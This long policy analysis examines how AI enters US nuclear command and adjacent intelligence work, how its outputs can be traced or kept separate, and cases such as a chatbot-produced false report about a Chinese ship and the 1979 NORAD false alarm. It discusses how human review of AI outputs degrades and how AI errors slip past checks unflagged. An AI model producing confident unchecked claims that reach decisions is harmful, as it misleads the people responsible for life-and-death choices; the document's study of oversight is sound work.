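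The two most famous cases are Soviet. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported with "highest" confidence that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. The other case is Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed the leadership. Accounts differ, but in the usual version officers would switch it on during a crisis, and sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground shaking would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system would check its links to the General Staff. If no order to stop came within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to a crew in a protected bunker.

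Nothing in the public descriptions of Perimeter requires machine learning. If AI is defined by technique, the Soviet Union could have run Perimeter and truthfully called its nuclear command AI-free. A state that removes its machine-learning models today would likewise fall back on older automation rather than unaided human judgement, and that automation has its own history of false alarms. This history doesn't make it worse than AI, and its failures are at least easier to diagnose and fix because engineers can find the rule that caused them.

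### Two statements from 2025

Much of the public argument over whether AI is already in nuclear command comes from people using "AI" to mean different things. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra, the institute's deputy director of nuclear policy, called AI "an unavoidable reality" in many of the capabilities that feed the US system. Two months later, Shanahan reported no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3.

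*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) defines AI much more broadly than the definition by technique does. It includes rule-based missile warning and expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge through a set of rules. By that standard, the Thule radar used AI in 1960. The paper's account of expert systems is also hard to apply, because it describes them as both deterministic and improving with experience. An auditor would need to know whether a given program can change its own rules.

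Taking out the rule-based systems removes missile warning as they describe it, along with the expert systems of the fixed kind. Four kinds of example remain:

- Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture
- image classifiers that watch for mobile launchers and submarines
- language tools that search messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension
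- algorithms that predict equipment failures

Pathfinder is the most significant, because NORAD is part of the warning chain. The image and language tools belong mainly to intelligence work, which Shanahan would class as "nuclear-adjacent", a category where he considers the integration of AI "all but certain". Mishra and Reiner do not name any language tool or failure-prediction system in service with nuclear forces. So most of the disagreement disappears once both sides define AI the same way and draw the boundary of NC3 in the same place.

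The remaining disagreement is about intentions, and the evidence on that is against Shanahan. In a March 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, STRATCOM mentioned opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". That same month Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a conference that "AI has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, according to *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025). Neuman wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces, which is about as direct a role as AI could have in NC3 short of making the decision. Shanahan may have meant that no state had approved such a programme, but "no evidence" was too strong a claim about what officers wanted.

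### What is known about use in 2026

Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any country used AI for any particular nuclear command purpose. The public record has improved a little since then, almost entirely for the United States.

Scharre and Depp (2026) give the most specific report, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their one nuclear example is the cybersecurity of NC3. A security tool that wrongly identified a communications node as compromised and cut it off could delay a warning or an order. Whether such a tool belongs on the list of consequential AI depends on whether it can act without a person's approval, which Scharre and Depp do not specify.

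Missile warning seems to be at an earlier stage. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Both tools would put machine-learning software close to the warning team's report. Agahi does not say that either is in operation.

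STRATCOM has said openly that it wants AI for planning and decision support. General Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that it was developing AI-enabled tools for this. A month later he said he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also denied that STRATCOM had, or would ever have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. He thereby ruled out a machine that makes the decision, but not software that drafts the options.

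Others describe faster change. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to integrate AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) uses contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering the systems that predict launches and select targets in advance. These accounts can be reconciled with Scharre and Depp's. The race is clear on the conventional side, whose intelligence tools also inform nuclear staff, and the Pentagon is so large that even a low priority can involve a lot of money and software.

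In late 2026, the United States most likely uses learned models to help defend nuclear networks and process intelligence that reaches nuclear planners, while developers work on models for missile warning. There is no public evidence that learned models are used to authenticate or execute a launch order. Much less is known about China. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says only that both China and the United States have been exploring AI in NC3. There is too little public information about Russia to make even a rough list of uses.

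Governments may not have a good list either. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), an account of an expert workshop, reports that participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI in NC3.

### Wherever there is a computer

Lin argues that the list could become very long. The nuclear enterprise uses computers everywhere, and machine learning is another way of programming them, so AI could appear in any part of it.

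Lin's argument is nearly right about what is possible, but old hardware is an exception. Until 2019, the network that carried messages to American missile crews stored data on eight-inch floppy disks, which hold about a megabyte at most. A small language model with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about a thousand of them, so nobody could have added one to that network unnoticed. Hays describes a shift throughout NC3 from old analogue equipment to digital designs. This modernisation is removing the accidental protection, so Lin's argument will be truer of the American system in 2035 than it was in 2015.

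Lin's argument is weaker as a prediction of where AI will turn up. Some tasks, such as checking whether a launch code matches the one on file, have an exact answer that a few lines of ordinary code can produce, and a learned model could only add errors. Other tasks lack the data to train a model. Lin does not claim otherwise, and he considers AI absurd for the launch decision itself. His argument is useful to an auditor because it sets an outer limit on the search. The auditor can skip places without a computer and begin with computers that are powerful enough to run a model and whose software people regularly change.

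### How AI arrives unannounced

Components change regularly, so one that is AI-free when the auditor inspects it can be AI-enabled a month later. Contracts often specify what software must do, such as reject 99 percent of false tracks, and leave the method to the supplier. A supplier who finds that a learned filter does better can ship it in a routine update. If the new version passes the old performance tests, the buyer has no reason to ask how it works.

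Nuclear networks are more isolated than office networks, and their operators test updates before installing them. This protects them from accidents like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But the tests check whether software works, so they may not reveal that an update has introduced an AI model. Sharing software with conventional forces adds to the risk. Kimball warns of accidents caused by misconfigured software that was intended mainly for conventional operations. The people who approve updates to such software may not have its nuclear users in mind.

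Commercial components bring in AI in a similar way. A camera may come with a learned program that sharpens its images, or a cybersecurity product with a learned detector of suspicious traffic. The main contractor may have bought the part from a subcontractor who bought it from someone else, so that nobody dealing with the military knows what is inside. An auditor who looks only for components labelled as AI will miss most of the AI in the system. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues more broadly that commercial firms largely drive AI's development, outside direct government control, and that AI interacts across nuclear systems instead of being confined to a discrete piece of hardware.

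A partial remedy is to require suppliers to declare any learned component in every version of their software and to provide a software bill of materials, which lists the program's parts. The list would often show the standard libraries that run neural networks, but it would not show a model that runs on a remote server and sends back only its answers, so the auditor would also have to check what the software connects to.

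If a programmer asks a language model for a new version of the fixed-threshold detector, and the model writes 200 lines of ordinary code, the finished program is not AI by technique. It contains no learned numbers, it gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read it. Judged by consequence, it is exactly as dangerous as the same 200 lines written by a human.

The origin of the code still matters. A model might introduce a subtle mistake that reviewers miss because the code looks tidy. If developers use the same model to write the software for both the infrared satellites and the ground radars, the same mistake could end up in both. This could cause a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes supposedly independent channels fail together, and so undermine the protection that two kinds of sensor are meant to provide. And if a model writes a million lines that nobody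 reads, the fact that someone could read them provides little assurance.

On balance, code written by an AI model should not make a function AI-enabled, provided people have reviewed and tested the code and no model is involved when it runs. Counting it would soon make "AI-free" an empty category, because so many programmers now use these tools, and would put readable code in the same class as an unreadable neural network. But the inventory should record which model wrote which code, so that engineers can keep a single model from writing both halves of a cross-check and can find the affected code if a model turns out to have a flaw.

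## Tracing where AI outputs reach nuclear decisions

An auditor can't tell from an inventory of AI components which ones matter to a nuclear decision. A language model in a regional intelligence office may never influence one, or it may have written the one sentence a president remembers from a briefing. To find out, the auditor has to trace each output from the tool that produced it to the leader who relies on it.

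### Drawing the graph

The natural way to trace AI outputs is to draw a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, holds or changes information, and may be a sensor, a database, a program, a written report or a person. Each arrow shows information passing from one node to another. The auditor marks every node that runs an AI model, then follows the arrows forward from each marked node until the path ends or reaches the decision. Everything along the way counts as AI-enabled, because its output depends on AI at least indirectly.

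In a hypothetical case, a president is deciding how to respond to a limited nuclear strike in a regional war. An image-recognition model scans satellite pictures and lists vehicles that may be missile launchers. An analyst uses the list in a report on missile movements, an editor puts the report into the daily intelligence summary, and a planner reads the summary before writing a paper on the president's options. Another analyst writes a report using only radio intercepts that a human linguist translated, and that report goes into the same summary.

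The report based on intercepts is AI-free, but the summary and the options paper are AI-enabled, even if the editor and the planner have never used an AI tool.

Marking the graph is quick even when it is large, because the auditor follows each arrow only once. Listing every route is much harder. If information passes through ten stages with three nodes each, and every node feeds all three nodes in the next stage, the graph has 30 nodes and 81 arrows but 59,049 routes from start to finish. Military networks are becoming more interconnected in this way. Kimball quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 expected targeting to change from a series of humans passing data along into something "more akin to a web". So an auditor should mark everything first and then study closely only the routes where a wrong output would do the most damage. Shanahan suggests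 mapping AI's possible influences in a similar order, from the most likely to the most dangerous.

To judge how much influence passes along an arrow, the auditor can change the output and see whether the next document changes. Suppose the image model had listed no launchers. If the analyst would have written the same report anyway, after counting the trucks by eye, the model's influence mostly ends there. If the report would have changed, the auditor repeats the test on the summary, and then on the options paper. Running this test in an exercise is better than asking people, who are often poor judges of what influenced them.

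The graph also has bottlenecks, nodes that every route must pass through. In the example, both analysts' reports reach the planner only through the daily summary, so one check there would cover both. But the summary's editor knows much less than the analysts about where each claim came from. A check closer to the decision therefore catches more but is less well informed.

An auditor needs two versions of the graph. One is a map of the system, drawn from technical documents and interviews, that shows where AI outputs can go. The other is a record attached to a particular report that shows where its contents came from. The map will miss informal routes, such as an officer forwarding an image by email, and the record exists only if someone kept it. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard format for such records that links each item to its sources and to the person or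 program that produced it. Getting hurried people and incompatible systems to use the format is a bigger obstacle than the technology.

### Where the trail breaks

The record of AI involvement can end with the first person who uses the output. The image model might list twelve vehicles, each with a confidence of about 70 percent, and the analyst might write that twelve launchers have left their garrison. That sentence omits the model and its confidence scores, and readers cannot tell from it whether the analyst checked every picture or none of them.

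People often fail to check AI outputs carefully. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets. According to that reporting, Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore keep the AI mark on everything an analyst writes from a model's output, unless there is a record that the analyst went back to the original material.

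Summaries also lose sources, because an editor who condenses twenty reports into two pages has little room to note where each claim came from. Intelligence Community Directive 206 addresses this by requiring American intelligence agencies to cite sources in the analytic products they distribute. But a citation only identifies a document, and may not show whether an AI interpreted it. If an analyst gives a chatbot three genuine documents and it misreads them, the analyst's conclusion will be wrong even though every citation is correct.

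Two reports that rely on the same AI model can look as if they independently confirm each other. Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American analysts relied heavily on almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories that all came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. A shared model can cause the same problem even when the reports have different sources, because it can make the same mistake with different raw material. An auditor can find the overlap by tracing both reports backwards and looking for nodes that appear in both traces. This works only if the records identify the underlying model, since two products with different names may run on the same one.

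The information a model leaves out is the hardest to trace. If software sorts a million messages and passes fifty to an analyst, a data-flow diagram won't show where the other 999,950 could have affected a decision. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows how much an omission can matter. On the first day, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI platform for command and targeting. According to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, the military missed a note identifying the target as a school.

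In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame human error. This is compatible with Keating's account, because people may have left an old record in a database and software may then have carried it to a target list faster than anyone reviewed it. An investigator tracing the target backwards would have found the old record, but not the note, which never became part of the chain. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

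### Shanahan's indirect pathways

Shanahan argues that a decision to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long chain of intelligence and planning, most of which lies outside formal nuclear command, where nobody has promised to keep AI out. Outputs from that part of the chain reach nuclear planners, "sometimes without explicit attribution". During a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, so he wants governments to study in advance how those outputs reach planners. He admits that no existing model or simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis, and he considers wargames and exercises crucial but insufficient.

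Project Maven, his first example, began with only image recognition, as the journalist Katrina Manson explained in a Carnegie Endowment interview, but has since grown much broader. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that more than 179 data feeds now flow into the Maven Smart System, and that it went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models. If 100 people each spent 12 hours a day reviewing targets, the increase would cut their time for each one from 72 minutes to about 14. These figures count targets processed, not struck, and many may need little review. But if any enter a nuclear targeting database, they keep the AI mark.

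Language models are the second pathway. Shanahan thinks they pose a more immediate risk than people realise, because analysts can use them for almost anything. In September 2025 he considered them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They have improved a great deal since, which weakens that objection, but their outputs still need tracing because people tend to check a tool less as it gets better.

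He also expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents would make the graph harder to draw. An ordinary image classifier has fixed inputs and outputs, so its arrows don't change. An agent chooses which databases to search and which other programs to run as it works, so nobody can draw its arrows beforehand. The only way to trace it is to log every step and keep the logs.

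Outputs from an enemy's AI can also enter the graph. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fake video of leaders making statements in a crisis, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts the indicators that warning staff watch. A state that removed all its own models would still receive AI outputs through its open-source intelligence.

His main practical proposal is that US leaders should, at a minimum, require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support the drafting of nuclear options. This would close one gap in tracing AI outputs, where an analyst passes on a model's finding as ordinary analysis. It would also take little effort and would not deprive anyone of a tool.

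The proposal has two weaknesses. First, readers will soon learn very little from a yes-or-no label, because nearly every assessment will be marked "yes". A useful disclosure would list the model, the step where the analyst used it, and any claim that nobody had checked against the original source. Second, the rule applies when someone writes a nuclear assessment, which may be several steps too late. If analysts at a regional command leave the chatbot out of their report, the nuclear planner who quotes it has nothing to disclose. The duty would therefore have to begin with the first analyst, even one with no nuclear role, and the label would have to stay with the claim through every summary.

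Tracing should also cover the leader's own use of AI. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the senior minority-party members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on topics including the retention of AI-related documents. If a president asks a chatbot a question directly, its answer reaches the decision without passing through staff, and a saved transcript is the only way to trace it.

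### The false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest public case of an AI error travelling along such a path came to light on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

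Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays the events as CNN's sources described them. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the military. Officials believed it and began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

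CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. Keating adds that CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials discovered the error. The timing of the check is roughly known, but not the reason for it. If it was a routine step before any boarding, it would probably catch the next error too, but if it depended on one officer's hunch, the next error might go unnoticed.

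The second use of AI, putting the chatbot's answer into the usual report format, probably did the most to hide the first. Readers can see that an answer in a chat window needs checking, but this one now looked like any other report, with no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Press coverage obscured the chatbot's role in a similar way, on a smaller scale. The one-line summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to an analyst, while the article attributes it to the chatbot.

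Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying information originated, answered CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, demanded investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, and asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" and cites the public report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, includes comments from academics, among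 them Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risk of putting speed before verification.

The story therefore relies on four anonymous sources, but it is credible because they gave specific details and the Pentagon had an obvious reason to deny it if it was false.

The false report described a wartime shipment of nuclear weapons components, which is a matter for situation monitoring, one of the five functions of nuclear command. It came from an analyst outside the nuclear system, using a chatbot that may have had no nuclear purpose. Nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and there is no public evidence that the report reached STRATCOM's planners. But one of CNN's sources said the mistake "almost started a war", and that war would have been against a nuclear-armed state. A president might later have had to consider nuclear options because of a false report produced with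 a chatbot that no inventory of NC3 software would have listed.

The incident is weaker evidence about how often such errors happen, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct or how many wrong ones went unnoticed. Human analysts make this kind of mistake too. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

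We can also learn little about missile warning from the incident. Officials had time to reread a report about a slow-moving ship, whereas a NORAD team has only minutes. The NORAD team can, however, check satellite and radar data against each other, while apparently nobody had an independent look inside the ship's hold. The closest nuclear equivalent is a slow crisis in which leaders ask what an enemy is moving, and why.

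### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

Earlier in 2026, a public dispute had already shown how far general-purpose models had spread in the US military. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wanted guardrails to prevent the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. According to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026), the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract when the company refused to remove the guardrails, and turned to OpenAI. The administration also announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's technology.

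President Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Claude within hours of announcing the ban, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Two sources confirmed this in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* and said the military was still using it.

Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* gives the best account of what Claude was doing. Citing several sources familiar with US operations, it reports that AI tools including Claude sifted through satellite data, signals intelligence and other material and flagged potential targets for commanders. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the general practice without naming a product, saying the Pentagon was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data (GZERO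 Media, *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, 2026).

The evidence about nuclear work is much vaguer. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that the Pentagon called for removing Anthropic's technology from military operations within six months. It also describes an internal memo with hints that the technology was in use in areas including nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare.

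"Nuclear weapons" in the memo could mean many things, perhaps only the laboratory research for which Anthropic already had an agreement. Missile defence is closer to nuclear command because it shares sensors with nuclear warning, but a model might only write maintenance reports there. The memo is good evidence that the Pentagon saw a need to look for Claude in nuclear-related work, but it does little to show that Claude had any role in nuclear command.

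The six-month deadline may be more informative, because the Pentagon could have blocked Claude in an afternoon if staff had only used it through a website. Six months suggests that contractors had built the model into other products, and that someone first had to find out which ones. The Pentagon probably had no complete map of these uses before the ban, so it had to trace them afterward, under pressure. However, the deadline could simply reflect the ordinary business of ending a contract.

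Such a map may not exist. Schuler, citing CNN, writes that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable, but the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

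Changing suppliers does not change the paths. If OpenAI's model replaces Claude at a node, every arrow into and out of that node stays in place. If many offices adopt the same replacement, they will all depend on one model again.

### When two channels share one model

A model used by many offices can put the same mistake into several reports, and a leader who reads them may take their agreement as confirmation. This is a common-mode failure. The short calculation that follows uses invented numbers to illustrate its size.

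Suppose two warning channels each give a false alarm once in 1,000 cases. A case here is an occasion when both channels assess the same event and there is no attack. If their errors are independent, the probability that both give a false alarm is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million cases.

Now suppose that both channels send their data through one model. The model makes a mistake once in 10,000 cases, and each mistake causes a false alarm in both channels. Each channel still gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases overall, so causes other than the model account for about 0.0009, and those causes are independent. The probability that both are wrong becomes

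0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.000101, or about once in 10,000 cases.

False agreement is now about 100 times more likely. If the channels handled ten cases a day, it would happen about once every three years instead of once every 270 years.

Testing the channels separately would not reveal the change, since each one still gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases. The shared model causes a tenth of each channel's false alarms but about 99 percent of the cases where the channels agree on a false alarm.

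Even a model that makes both channels more accurate can do this. Suppose it also reduces the false alarms from other causes to 0.0002. Each channel then gives a false alarm in about three of 10,000 cases, less than a third of the original rate. But both channels still give a false alarm together in about one of 10,000 cases, 100 times as often as before.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A mistake by the model might not affect both channels, because infrared images and radar tracks are very different inputs. If only a tenth of its mistakes affected both, false agreement would be about 11 times more likely, rather than 100 times. Real channels are also never fully independent, since the same international tensions can influence both teams. If the channels already agreed falsely once in 100,000 cases, adding the original shared model would also make false agreement about 11 times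 more likely. The calculation leaves out the opposite failure, in which the shared model makes both channels miss a real attack.

There is no public evidence that the United States sends infrared and radar warning data through a single learned model, but the Defense Innovation Unit's planned tool for combining warning data could do this. Intelligence analysts have probably already relied on a single model in this way, because two analysts in different agencies can easily ask the same chatbot about the same event. Using models from two companies would only partly help, because they are trained on much of the same text and can make the same errors.

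To keep false agreement at no more than double its original rate, a shared model could cause a double false alarm in no more than one in a million cases. To be 95 percent confident of that from testing alone, engineers would need about three million independent cases with no double false alarms. No military has that many realistic examples of a nuclear crisis. Engineers could simulate them, but the result would be only as trustworthy as the simulation.

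## Building a separation and testing whether it holds

Once an auditor knows where AI outputs go, engineers can try to keep them away from chosen functions. Within a state's own forces, this is ordinary engineering, because the engineers can inspect the code, cables and staffing and don't have to convince a rival of anything. They can choose from four main designs, and a real system would probably combine several.

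### Four designs

Physical isolation puts the AI-free function on its own computers and connects them to other networks only through one-way data links. A one-way link can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return path, so no hacker or software error can send data backwards through it. For an AI-free warning centre, the link has to point outward. Many secret networks use inward links to take in outside information without leaking any, but an inward link would let in any AI-written report sent through it.

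Isolation costs money because it duplicates equipment. After test data reached the live warning computers in 1979, NORAD set up a separate facility for developing and testing software. The facility cost $16 million (a little under $60 million in today's prices), according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), and it isolated only the testing. Isolation fails when AI models or their output get in by a route other than the network link. Someone has to carry software updates in by hand, and an update may contain a learned model. An officer in the isolated room may also have read an AI-written summary before the shift.

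A parallel AI-free channel allows AI into the warning centre but keeps a second route from raw sensor data to a human assessment. The United States had something close to this in 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, describes how the warning satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four major command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent the others its own analysis. Duty officers at the other three posts could therefore compare two separate computations of the same attack. The remaining sensors reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had no independent check on that data.

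Running an AI-free channel alongside the AI-enabled one protects against a wrong AI output if someone compares the two results. This design requires a second set of lines, processors and trained people. It fails if both channels rely on the same upstream component, since a shared model can make the two far more likely to agree on a wrong result. It can also fail if the crew on the AI-free channel sees the AI's answer first and then looks for evidence to support it, so the crew should record its own assessment before seeing the AI's.

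Engineers can instead add AI as an optional layer over a complete conventional system, for example as markers on a radar display that an operator can turn off. This protects the mission if the AI stops working. NORAD kept a standby computer for a similar purpose, and switched to it after the false alerts of June 1980. The conventional system is a continuing expense, because people have to maintain it and practise on it even though it seems unnecessary on most days. After a few years of neglect, it may be unusable even if it is still documented. The design also does not stop a wrong answer from influencing people while the AI is on.

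The simplest design is a rule that AI outputs cannot trigger certain actions, such as raising the alert level of missile crews or sending a launch message. Engineers can enforce it with a switch that only a person can close, or commanders can issue it as an instruction. US policy already includes a similar principle. Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Hays quotes, that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision.

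Such a rule prevents AI from controlling the weapon directly but not from influencing its use indirectly. In an extreme case that Lin describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a fully automated chain could run from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation, leaving a human leader to decide with only the information the AI supplied. The Pentagon's rules for conventional weapons have a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that its main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action.

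### Lin's six criteria

How much separation a function needs depends on what the AI would do there. Lin lists six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI in a nuclear setting less risky:

1. The stakes are low, and mistakes do little harm.
2. Commercial firms are pursuing the same application or a similar one, so the military can learn from them.
3. People have enough time to review the output.
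4. People can check the output against a clear ground truth, meaning a known right answer.
5. Engineers can separate the AI from the rest of the system.
6. Some independent mechanism can prevent the worst consequences if the AI fails.

Lin uses "separability" to mean that users and systems continue to operate competently when the AI fails or is unavailable. This is narrower than the four tests described earlier, which also cover finding the AI, tracing its influence and showing others that it is absent. The definition also combines failure and unavailability, which pose different problems. Users notice when an AI is unavailable, but a failing AI may keep producing confident wrong answers, and a backup does not help until someone realises they need to switch to it.

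Lin gives predictive maintenance as an example of a low-stakes use and real-time target selection as an example of one that leaves too little time for review. The table shows how all six conditions apply to these two uses and to warning fusion, in which software combines satellite and radar data to judge whether an attack is under way.

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Warning fusion | Real-time target selection |
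| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes | Yes, unless a vital part has no spare | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes, in airlines and factories | Partly, such as sensor fusion in self-driving cars | Hardly any |
| Time to review | Days or weeks | A few minutes | Seconds or minutes |
| Clear ground truth | Yes, engineers can test the part | Only afterwards, and there are no data from a real nuclear attack | Partly; analysts can confirm that a truck is a launcher, but not that striking it is wise |
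| Separable | Yes, by returning to a fixed replacement schedule | Only with direct sensor feeds and practised staff | Only if planners keep a usable list of targets chosen earlier |
| Protection if it fails | Inspections and spare parts | A second kind of sensor, and the option of waiting | A human veto before launch; nobody can recall a ballistic missile afterwards |

Lin says the six conditions have no common scale, but suggests that the more of them an application meets, the more likely it is to make sense. But counting them can mislead. Warning fusion could meet three or four after some good engineering and still be far more dangerous than a maintenance tool that met only two, because the consequences of failure are much worse.

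The list is more useful for showing what engineers can change. They can make the AI separable by keeping a parallel channel or a complete conventional system, and a rule against automatic action can provide some protection if the AI fails. They can sometimes also create time for review by moving the AI to an earlier stage. Lin considers AI less risky for choosing targets before a conflict, when planners can check each one, than for choosing them during it. Engineers can do little about the stakes, the commercial experience or the ground truth, which come with the task.

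### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow moved to the live display. It calls the usual "wrong tape" story, in which a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that story. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

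The data looked real because engineers testing warning software have to send it the messages that satellites and radars would send during an attack, in the same format and in a plausible order. The software then turns the messages into tracks and missile counts, as it would in a war. Unless someone labels the messages, nothing in them shows that the attack is simulated. NORAD's computers also automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

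*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, describes how people found the error. Officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had lines that carried critical data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, they noticed discrepancies that could not have occurred in a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but neither the radars nor the satellites, which were working normally, had detected anything to match. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts that time at eight minutes and the length of the test data at three.

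Accounts also differ on how strongly US forces reacted. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but lying would have been risky when so many officers knew what had happened, so his account is probably closer to the truth. NORAD did launch ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

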